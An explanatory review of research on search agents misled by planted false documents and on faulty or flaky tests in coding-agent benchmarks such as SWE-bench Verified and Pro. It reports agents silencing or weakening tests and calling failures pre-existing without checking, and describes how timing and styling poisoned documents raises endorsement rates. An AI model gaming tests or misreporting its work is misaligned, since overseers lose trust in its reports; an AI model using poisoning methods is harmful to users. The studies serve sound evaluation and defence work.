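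- When they put all the records and the false document into the prompt, so that the agent didn't have to search, it got 91 right and gave the planted answer to 8.
- A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised the score to 28.
- Two more specific instructions, which told the agent to rely on underlying records instead of summaries, raised it to 67 and 64.

Putting all the evidence in the prompt effectively sets r to 1 and leaves only δ₁, so the 8 planted answers suggest that GPT-5.4 usually recognises a refutation under those conditions. A long search is much harder, as the two runs in which the agent ignored refutations show. An instruction to verify can affect all three terms, since the agent may search longer, decline to answer or weigh the evidence differently.

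The specific instructions also reveal which kind of document is false. Every planted document in *DRNoise* is a summary and every true one is a record, so "trust the records" is always good advice there. On the web, a careful summary may be more reliable than raw records that an agent has to interpret. The score of 28 is the better guide to what a user could achieve without knowing which kind of document is false.

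### What makes a false page persuasive

*DRNoise* also tested whether agents pay attention to where a claim comes from. The researchers presented the same false answer as a trade-press review, an official audit report or an anonymous forum post. Of the questions GPT-5.4 had previously answered correctly, it switched to the false answer on 84.0% with the review, 82.7% with the audit report and 54.3% with the forum post. The forum post was also worded more tentatively, so its anonymity may not be the only reason for the difference.

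Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar pattern when agents wrote full reports. They tested two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers devised a false conclusion, checked it against authoritative sources, generated documents that supported it and added them to the programs' search results. They counted an agent as misled only if its report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

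None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when the researchers added no document, but adding just one raised the rate to 54.7%. Further documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

The researchers then varied how the documents looked, where they ranked and when they arrived:

| What varied | Share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
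| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social post 37.5% |
| Position in the search results | front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before the final write-up 85.5% |

Both studies suggest that agents discount weak sources somewhat, but that a prestigious source has little more influence than an ordinary professional one. Timing had a much larger effect. An agent can weigh an early document against everything it finds later, but when a document arrives just before the write-up, the agent does no further research that could turn up contrary evidence.

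Before the experiment, five models with search tools checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five also powered the agents. A model can therefore reject a document when its only task is to check it, yet rely on the same document when it is one source among many. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a request to check a document is a hint that something may be wrong.

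Google's Gemini Deep Research also endorsed the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, although it could still search the real web. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, and an agent may have good reason to trust files from its user more than pages it finds itself. Gemini gave more weight to a source's authority than the open-source systems did, and its rate was only 8% when the documents came from low-authority institutions.

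Without a defence, 60–76% of DeerFlow's reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to corroborate important claims lowered this range to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the three models, but Intern-S1-Pro's rate was 62% with both, higher than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent and could find the false documents again, so its check was not independent.

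### Credibility, relevance and truth

A bad search result may come from a disreputable site, miss the point of the query or be false. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) varied these three properties separately. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for every query. For each property, they set the share of documents that were good on that property to 0%, 50% or 100% and kept the other two properties at 100%. The study used 400 questions and 12 agent systems, which were built on two small GPT-5 models and several open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

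Source credibility had almost no effect on some systems. Search-R1, an open search agent, answered 78 to 80% of questions correctly whether or not the documents appeared to come from fake-news sites. GPT-5 mini was more cautious. At its lowest reasoning setting, it declined to answer 22.5% of questions when every source looked disreputable, up from 14.0%. At its highest setting, it kept searching, and the share of runs that reached the 100-search limit rose from 32.0% to 62.7%.

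Search-R1 looks better here on accuracy alone because the documents from disreputable sites were still true. Rousseau and colleagues therefore added a score that rewards caution. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer 0. Declining to answer earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that were credible, relevant and true. If half the documents are false but all are credible and relevant, declining earns half a point. Averaged over the three properties, Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37 with the worst documents. GPT-5 nano at medium effort stayed at about 0.84, although its share of correct answers fell by half. The score is generous to agents that run out of searches, which earn as much as those that admit they don't know.

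False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every document was off topic and in 59.1% when every document was on topic but false. SpiqaDR, a smaller agent, declined to answer 38.0% of questions when the documents were off topic and 15.2% when they were false. An agent can recognise an irrelevant page by comparing it with the question, but it needs another source or prior knowledge to recognise a false one.

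### Right answers from memory

Some agents in *DeepStress* gave correct answers even when every document was false. GPT-5 mini at medium effort got 60% of the questions from HotpotQA right in this condition. HotpotQA's questions are about facts in Wikipedia, many of which models learn in training. Without the search tool, the same model got 65.5% right. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about obscure facts, it got 2% right without searching, and nearly all systems failed when every document was false.

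A correct answer is evidence that an agent used its sources well only if the agent would have been less likely to give that answer without them. If a model learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, it can answer correctly even if it misreads a bad page or reads nothing. Rousseau and colleagues therefore argue that HotpotQA is unsuitable for testing search agents unless the same models also answer the questions without search.

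Memory can protect an agent from false pages, much as knowing arithmetic helped some models reject a broken calculator's answers. But a model that always preferred its memory would be wrong about anything that had changed since its training, and such changes are often the reason for searching. Questions about invented facts prevent a model from relying on memory. The suppliers in the *DRNoise* example exist only in documents the researchers wrote, so a model can't remember which one was punctual.

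### How far planted documents resemble the web

The false documents in these studies are plausible. A page like the report of the invented Google update can appear in search results without an attack on the search engine, although people can also poison search collections deliberately. But the rates at which agents accept planted documents are not the error rates a user should expect.

These acceptance rates apply only when an agent has already found a false page that bears directly on its question. If 2% of questions (an invented figure) led to such a page and an agent accepted it 80% of the time, these pages would cause errors in 1.6% of answers. None of these studies measures how often real questions lead to such a page, which probably varies a lot by subject.

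*DRNoise* also makes the truth unusually hard to find. The planted document almost repeats the wording of the question, while the true answer is spread across several records. For many everyday questions, at least one reliable page gives the answer directly, and GPT-5.4 did much better when the researchers added such a page. The benchmark more closely resembles work such as checking a company's accounts, where a press release may give a simple answer that differs from the one in the ledgers.

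The web is harder in other ways. *DeepStress* returns only one document per search, so its agents never have to compare conflicting results side by side. Some of its disreputable sources are almost caricatures, whereas false pages on the web may look respectable. The false documents in *DeepStress* also needn't agree with each other, so an agent that searches several times can look for the answer that recurs. This strategy is less reliable on the web, where many pages may have copied the same error.

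### Citations in deployed search systems

Audits of working products avoid planted documents, but they usually measure whether an answer matches its sources, not whether it is true. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches on Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They split these into 98,020 factual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages that Google cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, and 4.1% either contradicted a cited page or had sources that disagreed. According to WashU's summary of the study (2026), the 11% without support is an upper limit, because the researchers could not collect social media posts and some pages may have changed in the meantime.

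An average overview has about 13 claims, so even a modest error rate per claim affects many answers. Only 41.9% of the overviews had every claim fully supported. Better sources wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary matched it. The sites that Google cited had higher credibility ratings than those on the first page of ordinary results (0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The credibility ratings covered only 60% of the cited pages.

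Research agents that write long reports did worse in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). For the 11 commercial models in the study, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. The support figures may be too low, because the method treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence without its own citation, perhaps including some it was never meant to support. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit of public AI search engines, found that 40 to 68% of citations were accurate.

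Onweller and colleagues also found that citations became less accurate as agents searched more. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *DRNoise*, agents went wrong after searching too little, but *DRNoise* scores a single short answer, for which one more record can be decisive. In a long report, the agent has to match hundreds of claims with the right pages. An agent may well need to search more to find the right answer, but then have more trouble keeping track of its sources.

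Many of these errors arise when the agent writes its final answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through research systems in which a main agent directs several others. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent.

Some of the links that language models cite do not open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and found that between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all links did not open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. These pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete and may have missed some real ones. Dead links are among the easier errors to fix. In a separate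 experiment, three models with a link-checking tool reduced them to under 1%.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such pages may be accurate, but two of them may have drawn on the same source or copied each other, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears.

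In another test of AI Overviews, reported by The Decoder, the AI company Oumi checked both whether answers were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. The overviews were right about nine times in ten with Google's Gemini 3 model, more often than with the older Gemini 2. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi used language models as judges and adjusted the results for their error rates. The extra correct answers may have come from the model's memory or from pages that Google used but didn't link. In either case, a reader can't fully confirm the answer by following the links.

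## Tests that pass and fail on the same code

A test runs the agent's own code, so its verdict is usually more direct evidence about that code than anything the agent could read on the web. A flaky test is much weaker evidence, because its verdict also depends on something other than the code, such as how busy the machine was.

### What makes a test flaky

The table lists the main causes, each with a made-up line of Python that might test the invoicing program from the 29 February example.

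| Cause | Code in the test | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and concurrency | `start_thread(send_invoice); assert len(outbox) == 1` | The check runs before the thread has sent the invoice |
| Test order | `assert len(customers) == 0` | An earlier test added a customer and didn't remove it |
| Shared state | `os.environ["CURRENCY"] = "EUR"; assert new_invoice().currency == "EUR"` | A test running in parallel changes the currency to USD between the two statements |
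| Randomness | `assert max(random_prices(10)) > 50` | All ten random prices happen to be 50 or less |
| Unordered data | `assert list({"paid", "sent"}) == ["paid", "sent"]` | Python returns the two words in the opposite order |
| Clock | `assert new_invoice().date == date.today()` | Midnight falls between the two steps |
| Network | `assert get(EXCHANGE_RATE_URL).status_code == 200` | The exchange-rate website is down |
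| Scarce resources | `run(yearly_report, timeout=5)` | The machine is busy and the report takes six seconds |

Real cases are harder to spot. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, describe a test from a Java library that saves the same data twice and compares the two outputs. Each output includes the time to the nearest second, so the test fails if the clock moves to the next second between the saves. The researchers confirmed the cause by adding a two-second pause between the saves, which made the test fail every time.

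*FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a concurrency problem at the ride-hailing company Uber. A test sometimes failed with the message that an expected function call had not happened. The message did not include the reason, which was that the test sometimes ended before the call was made. The call ran in a background task, several functions and files away from the test.

Rerunning a test can even cause a failure. Ke (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Repair Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests with an LLM-Based Agent*, studied tests that pass the first time and fail when they run again in the same process. The following is a simple case:

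```java
void first()  { assertEquals(0, count); count = 1; }
void second() { assertEquals(0, count); }
```

The test `first` leaves `count` at 1, so it fails if it runs again before something resets the variable. The test `second` passes alone but fails after `first`.

The most common causes of flaky tests depend on the software and the kind of test. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) used language models to classify 559 reports of flaky tests that developers of the database SAP HANA had fixed between 2023 and 2025. Concurrency accounted for 23%, timeouts for 16% and the network for less than 1%. Many of the timeouts occurred because developers had set time limits close to a test's average duration. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 flaky tests that operate whole web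 applications and attributed 27% to the network or an outside service. One of these tests, which waited for live price data, failed 44 times and passed three times on the same version of the code.

A flaky failure is a false alarm only if the code is correct. In 6% of the SAP HANA reports, the cause was a defect in the database itself. Similarly, if a program occasionally sends an invoice twice, a good test will occasionally fail, and some customers will get two invoices.

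### How common flaky tests are

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things:

| What they counted | Setting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that gave both verdicts | 21,661 tests from 23 Java projects, each run 10,000 times (2021) | 3.7% |
| Versions of the code with flaky failures | 2,162 versions of Java projects (2026) | 0.32% |
| Failed test-suite runs that were flaky | Java projects on the build service Travis CI (2017) | 13% |

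The first figure comes from the FlakeFlagger dataset, which Gültekin and colleagues describe. It may be higher than average because the dataset's creators chose projects that earlier research on flaky tests had used. The second, from *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), is probably low because the researchers excluded versions that failed an initial check.

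The third figure matters most for an agent because agents react to failures. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites it along with the finding that 18% of all test-suite runs failed. Flaky failures therefore affected only about 2.3% of runs but made up roughly one in eight failures. An agent that rarely makes mistakes would see a higher proportion of flaky failures, because it would have fewer real failures and just as many flaky ones.

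### What a flaky verdict does to a repair

Suppose an agent has correctly fixed the 29 February bug and runs the 41 tests. One fails because the exchange-rate website didn't respond in time. The failure appears straight after the agent's edit, so the agent may assume the edit caused it and change correct currency code. It runs the tests again, the website responds, and all 41 pass. From what it has seen, the agent has good reason to credit the second edit with the pass. The patch now contains a needless change, and the agent may report a bug that never existed.

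The pass is very weak evidence that the second edit worked. If the test fails spuriously in 10% of runs, it would pass 90% of the time after an edit that does nothing and 100% of the time after a perfect fix, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the test were stable and had failed because of a real bug, an edit that did nothing would never make it pass, so a pass would be strong evidence that the edit had changed something relevant.

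A spurious pass has the opposite effect. If the program still sends some invoices twice but the test happens to pass, the agent stops work and submits the broken code.

We mostly have to infer how often agents make these mistakes from the way the loop works. No published experiment seems to have given coding agents randomly wrong test verdicts and measured the effect on their patches. The closest controlled evidence is about how much agents rely on tests in general. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, tested Meta's repair agent on 123 real failures. It solved 28.5% without automatic feedback after each edit and 43.9% when it received test results. *ExecCritic* (2026) found that feedback from model-written tests can help or harm a repair, depending on the quality of the tests, but its bad tests were consistently wrong rather than flaky.

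Meta's daily use of the agent provides more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. Some reviewers complained that the agent had proposed code changes for tests that were merely flaky. Meta then added a test run before the agent starts, to check that the test fails reliably, and moved the agent to a more consistent environment. Maddila and colleagues don't report how much these changes helped. One extra run can't catch every flaky test, since a test that fails spuriously 10% of the time has a 10% chance of failing that run too.

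*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google repair agent that skips tests already known to be flaky and tests that were failing before the developer's change. The first filter misses flaky tests that nobody has identified yet. Even with both filters, some of the agent's suggestions only silenced a test. One told the test program to skip it, and another caught the error that should have made it fail. If the failure was spurious, such an edit would look like a successful repair but remove a useful check.

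Early mistakes can also be hard to undo. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, concludes that further repair attempts seldom help once an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. A spurious test failure can easily lead to such a diagnosis, because the agent looks for a fault in code that has none.

### Reruns, majority rules and controls

A large test suite can often fail on correct code even when each test is very reliable. If 200 independent tests each fail spuriously 0.1% of the time, the chance that they all pass on correct code is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of full runs fail. An agent that runs the suite ten times during a task has an 86% chance of seeing at least one spurious failure.

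The usual remedy is to rerun the failing test. SAP HANA's test system reruns it three times, and Gültekin and colleagues cite an estimate that reruns for one part of its testing take 500 hours of computing a day. But a rule of "rerun until it passes" also gives wrong code more chances to pass. If wrong code passes 20% of the time, the probability that it passes at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The probability is the same if an agent makes five useless edits and runs the test once after each.

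The next table compares this rule with three others, assuming the runs are independent, the wrong code passes 20% of the time and the right code fails 10% of the time.

| Rule | Accepts the wrong code | Rejects the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 20% | 10% |
| Run up to five times and accept the first pass | 67% | 0.001% |
| Run five times and accept if at least three pass | 6% | 0.9% |
| Run five times and accept only if all pass | 0.03% | 41% |

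The majority rule does well here because the wrong code fails most of the time, but it often misses a bug that appears only occasionally. If the program sends an invoice twice in 30% of runs, a single run accepts the code 70% of the time, and a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time. More runs make the rule worse at catching this bug because most runs pass.

As a control, the agent can run the test several times on the code from before the edit and compare the failure rate with that of the edited code. If the test fails in three of ten runs both before and after, the agent has no evidence that the edit did harm. If it fails in none of ten runs before and eight of ten after, the edit is very probably at fault. Similarly, if the edited code passes but the old code now passes too, the pass can't be credited to the edit.

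The control needs enough runs to catch an intermittent failure. A test that fails with probability p fails at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 10%, ten runs include a failure only 65% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs. One failure after the edit and none in ten runs before it is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the failure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for testing agents themselves, adds an "inconclusive" verdict for cases with too few runs to decide. Coding agents could use the same verdict for flaky tests.

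Agents seldom run a failing test on the starting code to see whether it failed there too. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including some built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features in several stages. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23. Many of these explanations may have been right, since the new feature passed the benchmark's hidden tests in 45% of the stages that ended with a failure. But without checking, an agent can dismiss a real bug as an unrelated failure.

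This arithmetic assumes that tests fail independently, which is often unrealistic. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) analysed 810 flaky tests in the FlakeFlagger data and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were network problems and unstable outside software. Suppose the 200 tests above formed ten groups of 20 that always failed together. Only 1% of full runs would then fail spuriously, instead of 18%, but each of those failed runs would show 20 failures at once and look much more like a serious bug.

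Reruns can also fail for the same reason. If a test needs a website that is down for ten minutes, five reruns in the first minute will all fail, and an agent that goes by the majority result will wrongly attribute the failures to the code. Alternating between runs of the old and new code gives a fairer comparison, because an outage is then likely to affect both.

### Detecting flaky tests from their code

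Because reruns take a lot of time and computation, researchers have trained models to recognise flaky tests from their code. They reported F1 scores above 0.9 for some of these detectors. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the flaky tests and raises few false alarms. Gültekin and colleagues re-examined three detectors and found that their high scores came largely from the way researchers had labelled and divided the data.

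The first problem was that a model can learn to recognise repairs instead of flakiness, because the "non-flaky" examples in a widely used dataset are repaired versions of flaky tests. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) describe a project where almost all the repaired tests contained a line that reset a counter. A rule that looked only for that line reached an F1 score of 0.96.

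Two of the detectors also had a data leak. Their developers kept training the same model from one round of evaluation to the next, so it had already seen some of the tests it was later scored on. Without the leak, their scores fell from 0.95 to 0.88. When the training and evaluation tests came from different projects, the scores fell to 0.80, no better than labelling every test flaky. (These three figures are F1 scores averaged over flaky and non-flaky tests.)

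To separate the effects, Gültekin and colleagues built a dataset of 54,468 tests. They kept flaky tests that developers had confirmed, and counted a test as non-flaky only if it gave the same verdict in 500 runs. One model's F1 score for flaky tests was 0.75 when the same projects appeared in training and evaluation, but 0.04 when the projects were different. Labelling every test flaky would have scored 0.05. The model had apparently learned what flaky tests looked like only in the projects it was trained on.

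Some flakiness is visible in the code. On another dataset, the same kind of model found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unfamiliar projects. That dataset is mostly limited to causes a reader can recognise in a test, such as unordered data. But the researchers could identify a cause for only 42% of the 86 web-application tests, even with the logs of passing and failing runs.

The detectors used a small language model, but larger ones also did poorly. Berndt and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two open models to classify tests from their code, and the best result was only slightly better than guessing. Current models are much stronger, but they can't see a side effect in a helper function that isn't in the input. A coding agent can open that function, read the logs and rerun the test, so these results are weak evidence of how well an agent could investigate a particular failure.

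### Repairing flaky tests automatically

FlakyGuard, the system in use at Uber, begins by running a reported test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure. If the test never fails alone, the system runs it together with its neighbours. It records which functions ran during a failure, and a language model selects the relevant ones and proposes a change to the test. The system then repeats the runs, and every run has to pass before a developer sees the proposal. The results cover six months:

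| Stage | Tests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| FlakyGuard attempted a repair | 1,115 | |
| It reproduced the failure | 798 | 71.6% |
| It produced a repair that passed its checks | 380 | 47.6% |
| Developers accepted the repair | 197 | 51.8% |

Overall, developers accepted repairs for about 18% of the tests. In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible tests, FlakyGuard produced passing repairs for 66%, compared with 45% for a system that showed the model only the test code. This gap fits the evidence on detection, since the cause often lies outside the test. The comparison used OpenAI's o1, now an old model, and counted passing repairs without asking developers whether they were acceptable.

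Developers rejected some repairs for weakening the test. An easy repair for the missing background call is to make the call optional. The test then stops failing at random but can no longer detect a program that never makes the call. Li and colleagues told the model to change only test code, so FlakyGuard can't repair a timing bug in the program itself and may hide it.

Even 1,000 passing runs don't prove that a repair works. If a test fails once in 1,000 runs on average, it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 after a change that fixes nothing. Repairs are easier to check for tests that fail on a second run in the same process, because running them twice reproduces the failure. Ke's repair agent, using GPT-4, fixed 101 of 172 such tests in open-source Java projects. When Ke reported the results, the projects' developers had merged 58 of the repairs and rejected one.

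## Tests that are consistently wrong

A test can give the same wrong verdict every time. Rerunning it can't reveal the fault, because the fault is in what the test checks. Finding it requires comparing the test with the task's instructions, which an agent can't do when a benchmark hides its tests.

### How a stable test misleads

Suppose the issue to fix is that renewing a yearly subscription on 29 February crashes the program, when it should produce an invoice dated 28 February. The table shows four faulty tests for this fix.

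| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It demands an unstated detail | It calls a function named `last_valid_day`, which the issue never mentions | False negative: a correct patch without that function fails |
| It checks behaviour nobody asked for | It also requires refunds to work on 29 February | False negative: a patch that does everything in the issue fails |
| It covers too little | It checks only that the renewal doesn't crash | False positive: a patch that dates the invoice 1 January passes |
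| It contradicts the instructions | It expects an invoice dated 1 March | Both: a patch that follows the issue fails, and one that ignores it can pass |

Programmers wrote most benchmark tests to check their own changes, not other people's solutions to the same problem.

Whether to blame the test or the instructions is partly a matter of taste, because someone can fix the mismatch either by loosening the test or by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. In February 2026, OpenAI called tests with the first fault "narrow" and tests with the second "wide". By July it had renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

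### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The February audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The tests demanded unstated details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked unrequested behaviour in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other faults.

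The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, which faulty tests can cause. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. It was also unlikely to find tests that cover too little, since those make a task easier to pass.

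The pylint task shows how completely an unstated detail can decide a verdict. Pylint includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that it ignored type hints, such as the `str` in this example:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name:

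```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Python executes this line before it runs any test in the file. If an agent gives its function a different name, the import fails and so does every test. A perfect patch with a different function name therefore gets the same verdict as an empty patch. When the name differs, the failure is no evidence about whether the diagrams are right.

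The sympy task has the second fault. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should have returned 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

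The pull request behind the task fixed this small bug, but it also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not a prime number. The benchmark took the task description from the issue about the missing zero and the tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. A human programmer with the same description would probably fail them too.

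OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to exclude such tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from the original benchmark, in which a user asked whether an unused parameter in the library scikit-learn was a mistake. The test required a warning with exact wording, including the version that would drop support for the parameter. Three experts had reviewed every task before it entered the Verified set, so the 2026 audit also shows how easily reviewers overlook these faults.

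### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and published the results in July 2026.

An automatic filter first picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the full benchmark. In a parallel review, five software engineers checked each suspicious task, and this review marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

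These percentages refer to the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could still be too low, because tasks that passed the filter did not get the detailed review. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little, which engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

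Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 219 are, but a model that scores 80.3% fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete patches in some of them. In others, the model may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, did a smaller audit in May 2026. It drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. If half of all patches were correct, a pass would raise the probability that a patch is correct from 0.5 to 0.90, and a failure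 would lower it only to 0.21. Datacurve reported error rates of about 1% or less for its own benchmark, but it had an interest in that comparison, and the judging model can also make mistakes.

### Strict tests in a whole benchmark

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked every task in both benchmarks for overly strict tests. They gave each task's instructions and tests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models thought that some correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks that earlier audits and results had classified, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

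It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In one flagged task, a date-selection form in the web framework Django crashed when someone submitted a very large year. According to the issue, the form only needs to stop crashing, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

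These results also show how much OpenAI's choice of tasks mattered. The method flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best leaderboard submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

Agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. But hard tasks might be flagged more often, so Aggarwal and Hu tried to find out whether the tests had rejected good patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests only where they required something the instructions left open. The new tests still had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the old tests, 61% passed the new ones.

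Some of those patches are probably wrong, since weakening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen one requirement in tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. When the model could choose whether to loosen a test, it left all of these unflagged tests alone but loosened most of the flagged ones. This suggests the flags were right, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same model had been one of the two judges.

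If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. The researchers treat these gains as an upper limit. Perhaps more importantly, 28 of the 30 would change rank.

### Tests that cover too little

People investigate failures more often than passes, so a test that wrongly passes is easier to overlook than one that wrongly fails. For example, one task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, asks for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The task's tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes.

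Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong depend on how hard researchers look. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project that created plausible wrong patches and wrote extra tests to reject them. Those tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions. A more thorough search should find more wrong patches, but the 20% figure would be too high if some of the new tests rejected correct ones.

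METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers may also reject working code for being untidy or hard to maintain, so this doesn't mean that half of the passes were false positives. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

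Repairing a test can mean making it looser or stricter. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, has an example of each. In one task, the test required converting text from one internal format to another, and three patches by a Claude Opus model passed once the developers removed this check. In the other, the test checked only five types of error. The developers extended it to other types that the instructions required, and a patch that had passed then failed.

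### Repaired benchmarks

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that automatic audits had flagged. The new version repairs 391 of the original 731 tasks and drops 89, leaving 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
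| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests cover too little | 1 | 33 | Wrong patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

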